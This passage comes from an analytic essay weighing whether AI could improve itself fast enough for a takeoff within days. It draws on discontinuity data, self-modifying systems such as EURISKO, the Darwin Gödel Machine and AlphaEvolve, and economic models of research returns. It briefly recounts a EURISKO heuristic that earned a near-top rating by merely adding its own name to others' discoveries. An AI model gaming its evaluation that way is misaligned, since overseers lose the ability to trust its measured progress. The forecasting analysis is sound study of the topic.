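| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
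| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

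Large, robust jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, or roughly a 1 per cent chance per decade, but they accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress in these trends. The second figure is probably the better starting point for AI, because AI is changing much faster than most of these technologies did and may make a great deal of progress in a decade.

Neither figure is the probability of foom. A jump of 400 years measures how far the *Great Eastern* was ahead of its trend, but the ship took years to build. These technologies also didn't necessarily keep improving after a jump. The Egyptians soon built pyramids taller than Djoser's, but then nobody built anything taller than the largest of them for nearly four thousand years. The size of British warships had been growing roughly hyperbolically, and extrapolating that curve gave infinitely large ships in the late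 1860s. The *Great Eastern* appeared about a decade before that date, lost money for years, and remained the largest ship by many measures for about forty years. A takeoff through many factors of ten would presumably need one large gain after another, and only two of the 38 trends had more than one large, robust jump.

Some of the findings make a sudden change in AI more plausible. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump, so a jump may be a sign of faster progress to come. Grace also describes how gradual progress can produce a jump by crossing a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range to cross, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI might similarly get better at many parts of AI research without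 much effect, until it could do the last part that had required people. Research could then speed up abruptly, though a takeoff might still take months or years.

The investigation included two AI trends, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, and neither had a jump of even ten years. Two trends are too few to settle much. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Perhaps four of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, a rate of 8 per cent rather than 32. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability), AI Impacts considers the default chance of a jump "quite low" and finds the arguments that AGI is different "uncompelling, but not decisively so". That seems a reasonable reading of the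 record, and a takeoff in days must be less likely still, since it would require both a jump and extremely fast progress after it.

### What a small probability justifies

People who expect a slower takeoff also extrapolate, and Yudkowsky accused them of "making up fairy tales" to keep the curve smooth. Hanson thought historical trends pointed to a transition of several years, after which the economy would grow a hundred to a thousand times as fast. By his count, at most three episodes in human history had substantially changed the world's growth rate, so his forecast rested on very little data.

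This is a good reason to be uncertain about Hanson's forecast of several years. But someone can doubt that a takeoff will happen in days without making their own forecast, because the alternatives include six months, thirty years and never. Evidence against one of these isn't automatically evidence for a takeoff in days.

Another reply is that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves attention. If foom would kill everyone, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it would mean about eight million expected deaths. Nuclear regulators study accidents that are much less likely than one in a thousand. This is a convincing answer to anyone who would ignore a risk because it is speculative.

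Hanson had raised the difficulty with this reply when he invented UberTool. An investor might back the company for even a tiny chance of owning most of the world economy, but she would need a reason to believe it had that chance, and the size of the prize isn't one. Similarly, the number of possible deaths isn't evidence for whether the probability of foom is one in a thousand or one in a million. The lower probability would reduce the eight million expected deaths to eight thousand. Nuclear engineers can estimate the probability of a rare accident partly because they have measured how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable measurements for every stage of a takeoff in days, though the possible scale of the harm is a reason to look for them.

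The lack of evidence justifies low confidence that a takeoff would happen within days, and Thorstad reaches roughly the same conclusion. He does not claim that explosive growth is physically impossible, and a lack of evidence couldn't show that it is. To rule out a takeoff in days, a critic would have to identify a step in improving AI that takes longer than that and show that even a very capable AI could neither skip it nor speed it up enough.

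## How far can a program get by rewriting its own code?

A new version of a program can start running seconds after it is written. If an AI could gain most of its ability by editing its own source code, each round of improvement might be short enough for a takeoff in days. Since the 1970s, researchers have been building programs that change their own rules or code, and these programs provide some evidence of how far this approach can go.

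### EURISKO and the compiler

EURISKO grew out of AM, a program that Lenat completed in 1976 to make discoveries in mathematics. AM started with simple ideas about sets, and a large collection of heuristics (rules of thumb) steered it towards ideas that seemed worth examining or combining. It discovered numbers and then primes, but found less and less after that. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attributed this to AM's inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Lenat therefore wrote EURISKO to explore heuristics as well, by applying them to each other.

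This turned out to be much harder than adding another branch of mathematics. AM stored each mathematical idea as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp, and found new ideas by making small changes to that code. For example, deleting one condition from a test of whether two lists are identical gives a test of whether they have the same length, which is close to the idea of a number. Small changes often produced sensible mathematics because Lisp's basic operations are close to mathematical ones. A heuristic took far more code, and a small change to it usually produced nonsense, so Lenat had to design a new language in which each small part of a heuristic meant something on its own. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) drew the lesson that the form of such a program's code must be closely linked to its meaning. He also noted that no generation of automated super-mathematicians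 had followed AM.

EURISKO's improvements therefore depended on a language that a person had invented, and the program couldn't invent the next one. It still helped Lenat win the national championship of a space-battle game in 1981 and 1982, although he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit. But EURISKO was also bad at recognising improvements. One heuristic it created soon earned nearly the highest possible rating, but Lenat found that the rule only added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable.

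Like Yudkowsky before him, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used his 2021 *New Yorker* essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, to discuss compilers that translate their own source code into machine code. *Self-hosted Compilers and Bootstrapped AI* (Rickard, 2023) gives Go and Rust as examples. Go's first compiler was written in C and Rust's in OCaml, and each language's compiler is now written in that language.

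Suppose a programmer writes a new compiler that produces much faster machine code than her old one. She has to translate it with the old compiler first, so it runs slowly and takes ten minutes to translate a large program. She then has it translate its own source code, and the new copy does the same job in five minutes. If she repeats this step with the fast copy, she gets the same program again, because a compiler's output depends on the source code she gives it, which hasn't changed. To gain more speed, someone has to think of a better way to translate programs. Chiang argued that AI could likewise improve itself only up to a point.

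The comparison works well for a program that applies a fixed set of rules to itself, but less well for one that can come up with new rules. Current AI models can propose a new way to optimise code, write it and test it, so they don't have to stop after one gain.

Self-rewriting programs also face theoretical objections. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested that a program may have to be more complex than it can itself understand before it can improve itself. A program that used all its memory to model itself would also have no room to record the result. These objections aren't very strong, because programmers regularly improve software that no single person understands. They change one part and test whether the whole works better, and a program can do the same to a copy of itself. Yampolskiy's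 other point, that nearly every change makes some things better and others worse, is more serious. EURISKO's name-adding rule shows what can happen when a program measures the wrong thing.

### What a present-day AI can edit

Lenat's programs consisted entirely of rules and data that a person could read. Most of what a current model can do is stored in its weights, so an AI trying to improve itself has four things to edit.

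| What the AI edits | What has to run again | When a gain could appear |
|---|---|---|
| The program around the model | Tests of the new version | Within minutes or hours |
| The training code | Small trial runs, then usually the full training run | Usually with the next model |
| The training data | The stage of training that uses the data | After a short final stage, or only with the next model |
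| The weights | Tests, if anyone knew which numbers to change | At once, in principle |

The program around the model includes the model's instructions, its tools and the procedure for checking its answers. Changes to this program can take effect in the middle of a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent as the first software agent to develop itself continuously while it runs, mainly by improving its tools.

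Some changes to the training code, such as speeding up a common calculation, let developers get the same model sooner or for less money. Other changes affect what the model learns. A new network design, for example, is of no use until someone has trained weights for it.

New training data can be quicker to use, because developers can add a skill to a finished model with a short extra stage of training. An AI could produce this data by writing and solving thousands of programming problems. But according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, models that train on their own output without any outside signal get worse. They learn their mistakes too. If a separate program runs each solution and discards those that fail, the model can learn from the rest. This works for programming and much of mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but most other work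 has no such check.

Editing the weights directly would come closest to the 2008 picture of a mind that rewrites itself in the computer's memory. Researchers can do this on a tiny scale. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But nobody knows which weights to change to make a model a better researcher. An AI that learned to read its own weights could perhaps avoid retraining, which is one of the few ways the 2008 picture could still come true. To do so, the AI would have to understand neural networks far better than anyone does now.

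### Systems that have edited code to improve AI

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the clearest test so far of the first kind of editing. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

The experiment started with a simple programming agent, made up of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examined the logs of its own test attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the new version and added it to the archive if it could still edit code. After 80 rounds,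 the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. A separate run, in which OpenAI's o3-mini solved the tasks, raised the score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

The run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and incurred, in the paper's words, "significant API costs" (fees for using the model). Two rounds ran at a time, each lasting about eight hours. The agents made ordinary improvements, such as learning to view part of a file instead of all of it and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

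One comparison in the paper supports the idea of recursion. In a second version of the experiment, the original agent made all the changes, so the skill of the agent making them stayed the same. This version's results rose at first but soon levelled off, while the self-modifying version kept improving. Getting better at programming had apparently made the agents better at improving themselves, which Yudkowsky's argument requires.

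The underlying model never changed, however, and Zhang and colleagues regarded its abilities as a limit on the whole system. The final agent did about as well as the best open-source agent designed by people, and less well than the best proprietary ones. We don't know whether a longer run would have gone further. The researchers also tried different models inside the finished program, which solved 33 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with o3-mini and 59.5 per cent with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved only 19 per cent inside the original program, so the code around a model can matter a great deal. But once that code was good, most of the remaining difference in scores came from the model.

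The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could not edit the procedure that turned test results into instructions for the next change, which people had written. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable too. On Polyglot, the new system's gains were only comparable to those of the earlier one. They should have been far larger if extra freedom to redesign the improver were enough for runaway progress. The new system's main advantage was that it also worked outside programming, in reviewing scientific papers and designing reward rules for robots. The methods it developed there, such as keeping a memory of past attempts, then helped it improve agents that graded mathematics. That is real progress in learning how to improve, but the underlying models were again frozen, and the paper explicitly does not claim self-accelerating improvement.

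Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that edits code, including the code that trains AI models and runs data centres. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. The system found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing power. It also made a calculation used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent, and simplified a circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip.

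AlphaEvolve made one widely used piece of AI code up to 32.5 per cent faster, which Chiang's compiler couldn't have done. Compilers usually optimise such code so heavily that engineers leave it alone. But a large improvement in one component may achieve little overall, as the figures for Gemini show. A calculation that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time. If this saved 1 per cent of the training time, the calculation can only have accounted for about 5 per cent of it, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve would need 69 successive savings of 1 per cent to halve the training time. The changes also didn't make the Gemini models that proposed them any more capable, since the benefit went to later training runs.

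A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing AI chips. It had also taken two days to find better rules for managing a memory cache, a job that had previously taken people months. The report doesn't include a further reduction in Gemini's training time. The largest gains in training speed were at other companies. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, used AlphaEvolve to train its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast, and the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Both companies had probably optimised their code less thoroughly than Google, which would have left more for AlphaEvolve to improve.

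A smaller experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shows how such a search progresses. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes how he trained Nanochat, a chatbot about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, in three hours on a single computer with eight AI chips. Over some months, he cut this to just over two hours. In March 2026 he handed the task to an AI agent called Autoresearch, which reduced the training time to 1 hour 48 minutes in two days and to 1 hour 39 minutes after another five days.

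The total improvement was 18 per cent, which is impressive because Karpathy is an expert and had already spent months on the problem. The agent chose better starting values and widened the stretch of text the model could take into account. None of the changes was very new, but Karpathy had missed them. The gains slowed during the week, from about six minutes saved a day in the first two days to less than two minutes a day in the next five. A week is too short to establish a trend, but we would expect this slowdown if the agent found the easy improvements first. The agent was also improving a small model while the much larger model behind the agent stayed the same, so the experiment wasn't a closed loop.

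Such tools can still be important. As *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* points out, the sceptics' results put no limit on what AI systems could achieve by making bounded improvements under human direction. An 18 per cent saving in a week would be very valuable to a company that spends billions on training. The company would get its next model sooner, and its researchers could use the spare chips for something else.

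### Architecture and content

Lenat came to believe that EURISKO's main problem was how little it knew. He then spent decades on Cyc, a vast collection of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Hanson praised Cyc in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He thought that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that people overrated architecture, the overall design of a system. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into the design of minds to matter much more. If Hanson was right, a program would gain less from rewriting its own code than from acquiring more knowledge.

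Hanson restated his view in November 2026. He bet that clever people have better brain hardware for applying the same large stock of inherited, task-specific methods, rather than a few better general methods of learning. He compared an AI that excels only at mathematics and programming to a country that trains everyone in mathematics and then tries to live by selling mathematical advice. Even if AI did improve itself extremely fast in those two subjects, he expected it to take decades to spread through the world economy, because those gains wouldn't help it learn most other jobs much faster.

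The success of general-purpose learning methods is the main evidence against him. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules of Go and played 4.9 million games against itself. Within three days it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. Yudkowsky took the rapid progress in Go as a sign that something like foom doesn't require self-improvement, only a better and simpler design. Large language models then learned to translate, write programs and answer medical questions with one kind of network, and nobody had to enter the facts by hand.

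A general method still has to get its content from somewhere, though. The rules of Go contain everything a player needs to know, so a computer can generate as much experience as it has time for, but an AI can't find out how a drug affects the liver by playing against itself. Language models got their knowledge from trillions of words that people had written. Learning from text has worked far better than entering facts by hand, so Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc looks misplaced. But he was right that a capable system needs an enormous amount of content, and rewriting source code doesn't supply it.

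His forecast for the wider economy matters less here, because to improve itself an AI would need to be good at AI research, not at selling insurance or repairing roofs. Much of that research is programming, which AI systems learn quickly because computers can check the results. But researchers also have to judge which ideas are worth an expensive experiment. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* lists this "research taste" among the abilities that current systems lack. If AI can learn it as readily as programming, Hanson's objection doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. If learning it takes years of experience with large experiments, that could slow the whole loop.

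### How much room is left in software?

We can't infer from the gains so far what a much more capable AI could do, since it might find large improvements that everyone else has missed. How large they could be depends on how far current software is from the best possible.

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on AI and computer graphics, argued in 2023 that large gains were unlikely to come suddenly. He began with hardware, because Yudkowsky had claimed that the human brain was about a million times less efficient than physics allows. By Cannell's estimate, the brain performs around 10^14 operations a second at its synapses (the connections between nerve cells) on about 10 watts:

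10 watts ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^-13 joules per operation.

A millionth of that is 10^-19 joules. At body temperature, a conventional computer must use at least 3 × 10^-21 joules to erase one bit of information, and much more to do it reliably. Each synaptic operation handles many bits, so Cannell concluded that no conventional machine could achieve a millionfold saving. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in theory do better, but he expected them to be impractically large or limited in other ways.

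He also didn't think an AI could quickly take over enough existing hardware. He estimated that training a system equal to a human would take between 10^24 and 10^26 calculations, and he assumed that each further level would take ten times as many as the one before. He thought there were roughly one million high-end AI chips, which together could perform about 6 × 10^26 calculations in a week. At his upper estimate, that isn't enough for even one level beyond human. There are many more chips now, but on his assumption ten times as many chips would add only one level. To go much further in a week, an AI would need far better software.

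Cannell thought this unlikely because evolution had searched for good ways to learn for hundreds of millions of years and had repeatedly arrived at similar kinds of brain, and AI researchers had then arrived at neural networks too. He added that the brain's lifetime of learning takes roughly as much computation as people thought OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, so neural networks didn't seem wildly wasteful. In video games, programmers have usually needed only a few years to get nearly everything out of a new generation of hardware. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) had used Bostrom's formula to reach a similar conclusion, that the barriers to an explosion through better algorithms were prohibitively high and that data and hardware would set the limit, though it did not call this a decisive argument.

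One of several objections from Cannell's readers was that the same amount of hardware can produce very different results. Einstein's brain used about as much energy as anyone else's, yet he contributed far more to physics than most people could have. Cannell attributed much of the difference in such cases to an early start, long concentration and luck. He also thought that ability levels off at the top, since he didn't think even von Neumann was ten times as capable as Einstein.

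Another reader objected that the same argument would also imply that humans couldn't have far surpassed chimpanzees, whose brains are presumably efficient too. Cannell replied that humans did so by sharing knowledge through language, and that such a transition can happen only once. This reply isn't very convincing, because farming and industry transformed human life again long after people had language. AI systems could also copy everything one of them has learned, which people can't do.

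The comparison with video games also has a weakness. Studios try to save programmers' time more than computing power, so they leave waste in their software that a tireless AI could remove. Klarna's doubled training speed may be an example.

Cannell's strongest argument concerns the energy each operation uses. It doesn't limit how far better software could reduce the number of operations an intelligent system needs. Human learning suggests that software could improve a lot. People hear and read perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood, while developers train large models on trillions. People also learn by looking and acting, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but current training methods are probably far from the best possible.

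The history of GPT-2 also suggests that there is room for improvement. The original training run took 168 hours on 32 chips, or 5,376 chip-hours, according to Hindustan Times. Karpathy's run took three hours on eight chips, or 24 chip-hours, which is 224 times less. Newer chips account for part of this, but even if each were ten times as fast as the old ones, better software and data would still have cut the computation needed more than twentyfold.

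Cannell saw room for perhaps a few factors of ten in software improvement, though he thought developers would need much of it just to reach powerful AI. One of his critics expected software alone to provide a tenfold to thousandfold gain before hardware became the limit, and guessed that this would take six to twelve months. The hundredfold gain that a takeoff in days might require is within that range. But the twentyfold gain for GPT-2 took researchers about seven years, and an AI could make a similar gain in days only if it found improvements hundreds of times as fast, even after using up the easy ones.

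## Do improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them?

Research in a field tends to slow down because later discoveries usually take more work than early ones. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where an angler catches the careless fish near the surface first, then waits longer and longer for the rest. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Developed countries spent over 60 per cent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

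The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found the same pattern in a variety of industries. They concluded that "ideas, and the exponential growth they imply, are getting harder to find", according to *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* by the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank.

Thorstad argues that an AI researcher would also find improvements harder to come by over time, because the supply of easy discoveries shrinks no matter who does the research. He makes a small concession to the view that only human researchers face this problem. Research gets harder partly because people have to learn more and more before they can contribute, and an AI can hold far more knowledge than a person.

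The AI researcher François Chollet made a related argument in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He pointed out that science already improves itself, because scientists use the instruments, computers and theories that earlier science produced. Yet in his view, science has advanced at a roughly steady pace while the effort put into it has grown exponentially.

Progress doesn't slow, however, if research effort grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, despite the eighteenfold rise in the research it required, because companies paid for that research. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of transistors. If the chips had done the research, and chips with twice as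 many transistors had done twice as much of it, progress would have kept accelerating even though each improvement was harder to find.

Better chips didn't produce proportionally more researchers, and scientific discoveries don't either, which weakens Chollet's comparison. AI might be different because more efficient software would let the same computers run more AI researchers, so each improvement would directly add to the effort behind the next one.

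### When the loop accelerates

In 1995 Charles Jones published an equation that separates the difficulty of finding ideas from the effort that people put into it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent work applies it to AI:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed amount of compute yields, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant representing each researcher's productivity.

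The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them try the same ideas or spend time coordinating.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises. If β is 0, the same researchers can raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If it is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the annual growth rate they can achieve by about 29 per cent.

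With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows for any β above 0, just as in Thorstad's pond. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute, C. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = C·A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Since δ and C don't change, the speed of improvement is proportional to A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because there are more AI researchers, and divides it by 2^β because the remaining ideas are harder to find. The loop accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that

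r = λ/β > 1.

The ratio r, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles. It was about 5 for Moore's law. If r is exactly 1, a fully automated loop grows exponentially at a steady rate. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p, which is a different number, although both pass 1 at the same point. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5.

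The equation measures efficiency because there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has led at best to linear gains in performance, for instance in the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs. But as Ord explains, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. If a program gains 400 points every few years, it improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise tenfold with each gain. The same record can look linear or exponential depending on the scale, so we can't infer from it whether returns to intelligence diminish.

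Measuring efficiency avoids this problem, but it leaves out any improvement in each AI researcher's intelligence. Ord therefore calls the result "a labour explosion" and treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Other assumptions in the model favour faster progress. It assumes that every gain takes effect at once and that AI researchers need nothing except the chips they run on.

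### From acceleration to daily doublings

An accelerating loop can still take years. Suppose AI takes over all the research and the first doubling of efficiency takes 120 days, a pace of about eightfold a year. This is a fast start, near the top of the range of estimates for recent progress, 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

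In the model, each doubling takes 1/2^(λ−β) times as long as the one before. The table compares two cases in which ideas get harder to find at the same rate but researchers duplicate each other's work to different degrees.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | λ = 1, β = 0.5 (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the previous one | 93% | 71% |
| Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) | 2.5 years | 13 months |
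| Length of the tenth doubling | 64 days | 5 days |
| Doublings before each takes a day | About 69 | About 14 |
| Time until each takes a day | 4.9 years | 13 to 14 months |

Both loops accelerate, and mathematically both reach infinity soon after the doublings become daily. But when r is 1.2, it takes almost five years to reach daily doublings, and by then software would have to be about 600 billion billion times as efficient as at the start. If software gains ran out at a thousandfold, the upper end of the range that one of Cannell's critics gave, each doubling would still take two months when the gains ended.

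When r is 2, the last few doublings before a thousandfold gain take days each, which is much closer to what proponents of foom expect, but people would have had about a year of accelerating progress first. The speed also depends on more than r. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, r is again 2, but the loop takes about 21 months to reach daily doublings, because the growth rate depends on the difference between λ and β, not their ratio.

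No value of r shortens the first doubling. To fit ten doublings into one week, the loop would have to start about 57 times as fast when r is 2, or 128 times as fast when r is 1.2. Full automation might speed up the start by suddenly adding millions of AI researchers. If that made progress ten times as fast on the first day, ten doublings would take 40 days when r is 2 and 90 days when it is 1.2. Both would be very fast takeoffs, but a takeoff within a week would need a much larger initial jump, which the returns to research don't provide.

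### Estimates of r

One reader of *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* objected that the best quantitative models of AI's effect on technology and the economy predict an explosion. But such models depend heavily on the returns to research, which are hard to measure.

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast a technology has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. For example, r is 1 if efficiency and effort both triple every year, and 2 if efficiency rises ninefold while effort triples.

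Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho applied several such methods to software in a 2024 paper. Their estimates of r fell on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error, and were about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in 2025 that r for AI software could well be above 1. In a follow-up, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a midpoint of 1.2. That range includes both loops that fizzle out and loops that accelerate steeply.

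The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of the loop in 2026. They found that each unit of AI progress had cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because Moore's law also kept getting harder to sustain and its r was still about 5.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because they take software efficiency to triple each year, and the number of people at leading AI companies and the supply of chips for experiments to grow at about the same rate. Their figure could easily be wrong. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as a more recent estimate suggests, the same growth in effort implies an r of about 2.1. If it has grown 2.5-fold a year, as estimated for pretraining alone (the stage in which a model learns to predict text), r is about 0.8.

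The growth of research effort is just as uncertain. AI companies don't publish how they divide their spending between researchers, experiments and AI models that help with research, and the split may be changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort has been growing faster than the paper assumes, the true r is lower than its estimate.

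All of these estimates also describe research by people, with or without AI tools. Applying them to a fully automated loop assumes that AI systems doing research would duplicate each other's work about as much as people do and would run out of ideas at about the same rate. That assumption is a reasonable starting point, but there is no data from a fully automated loop to check it against.

### How strong the loop is today

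The condition that r must exceed 1 applies when AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, a doubling of software efficiency doesn't double the amount of research, so the loop is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues add this missing step. They ask whether AI progress could accelerate without any growth in human labour or compute, and they multiply three quantities to find out:

- The returns to research, r.
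- How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
- How much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency rises.

The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Their data imply that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r is 1, research effort has to double for the next doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last. To keep up that pace, the 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent per point.

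The actual gain has probably been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported that a newer Claude model made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent per point. At that rate, the loop would have a little over half the strength it needs.

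A wider METR survey of technical workers found self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, that is about 2 to 4 per cent each, which would make the loop roughly four to seven times too weak. People's estimates of their own productivity are unreliable, so neither survey is precise. Someone who writes code four times as fast also doesn't do research four times as fast if she spends much of the day on other things.

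The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on r. The next table shows how it changes with the estimate of software progress, assuming research effort triples every year.

| Growth in software efficiency per year | Implied r | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would be enough to sustain the loop, but the gains in METR's survey still would not be. So the finding that the loop is currently too weak depends on the figure used for software progress, and researchers' estimates of it differ by a factor of three or more.

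In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers who wrote the paper called the calculation "very loose" and said they intended it as a first draft. They listed several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The gain in research productivity from each ECI point also seems to be rising. The paper notes that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which was much use to a researcher.

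A smooth trend in AI progress wouldn't prove that the loop is weak either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, which works like k in Fermi's reactor. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be rapid for other reasons while the number is still below 1. Ord adds that a measurement over a limited range can't show what will happen later, because r may rise or fall as AI improves. If the measured value is near the threshold, a small error can switch the forecast between an explosion and a slowdown.

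One reason to expect r to fall is that AI may help with only some parts of the work. Progress then speeds up only until those parts use little of the total resources. The same limit applied to AlphaEvolve's faster calculation for Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary speedup a "growth spurt". They expect the biggest early gains in work that computers can check with little computation, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of network.

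*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several prominent researchers have said that today's agents contribute to advanced research but pick only the low-hanging fruit. If that remains true, a new agent might produce a burst of improvements and then very few until someone builds a better one. But a better agent can reach higher branches, so we can't infer from the model whether the bursts will get larger or smaller.

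Money might keep a weak software loop going. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that help each other, so that better software can speed up chip design and better chips can speed up software research. In the model, AI also raises economic output, which pays for more research. These effects can offset diminishing returns even if software alone could not. They are already visible to some extent, since AI companies use their revenue and the prospect of future revenue to buy more chips. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column in World Commerce Review, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. But companies have to earn or raise the money, build the chips and find the electricity, so this route offers little support for a takeoff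 in days, though it could lead to explosive growth over years.

### Many agents at once

The futurist Ramez Naam is more doubtful that the loop can sustain itself. In a guest essay on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026, he calculated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so, and stronger still to run away. His result is close to that of METR's survey and well below that of Anthropic's. Naam calls his calculation tentative and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

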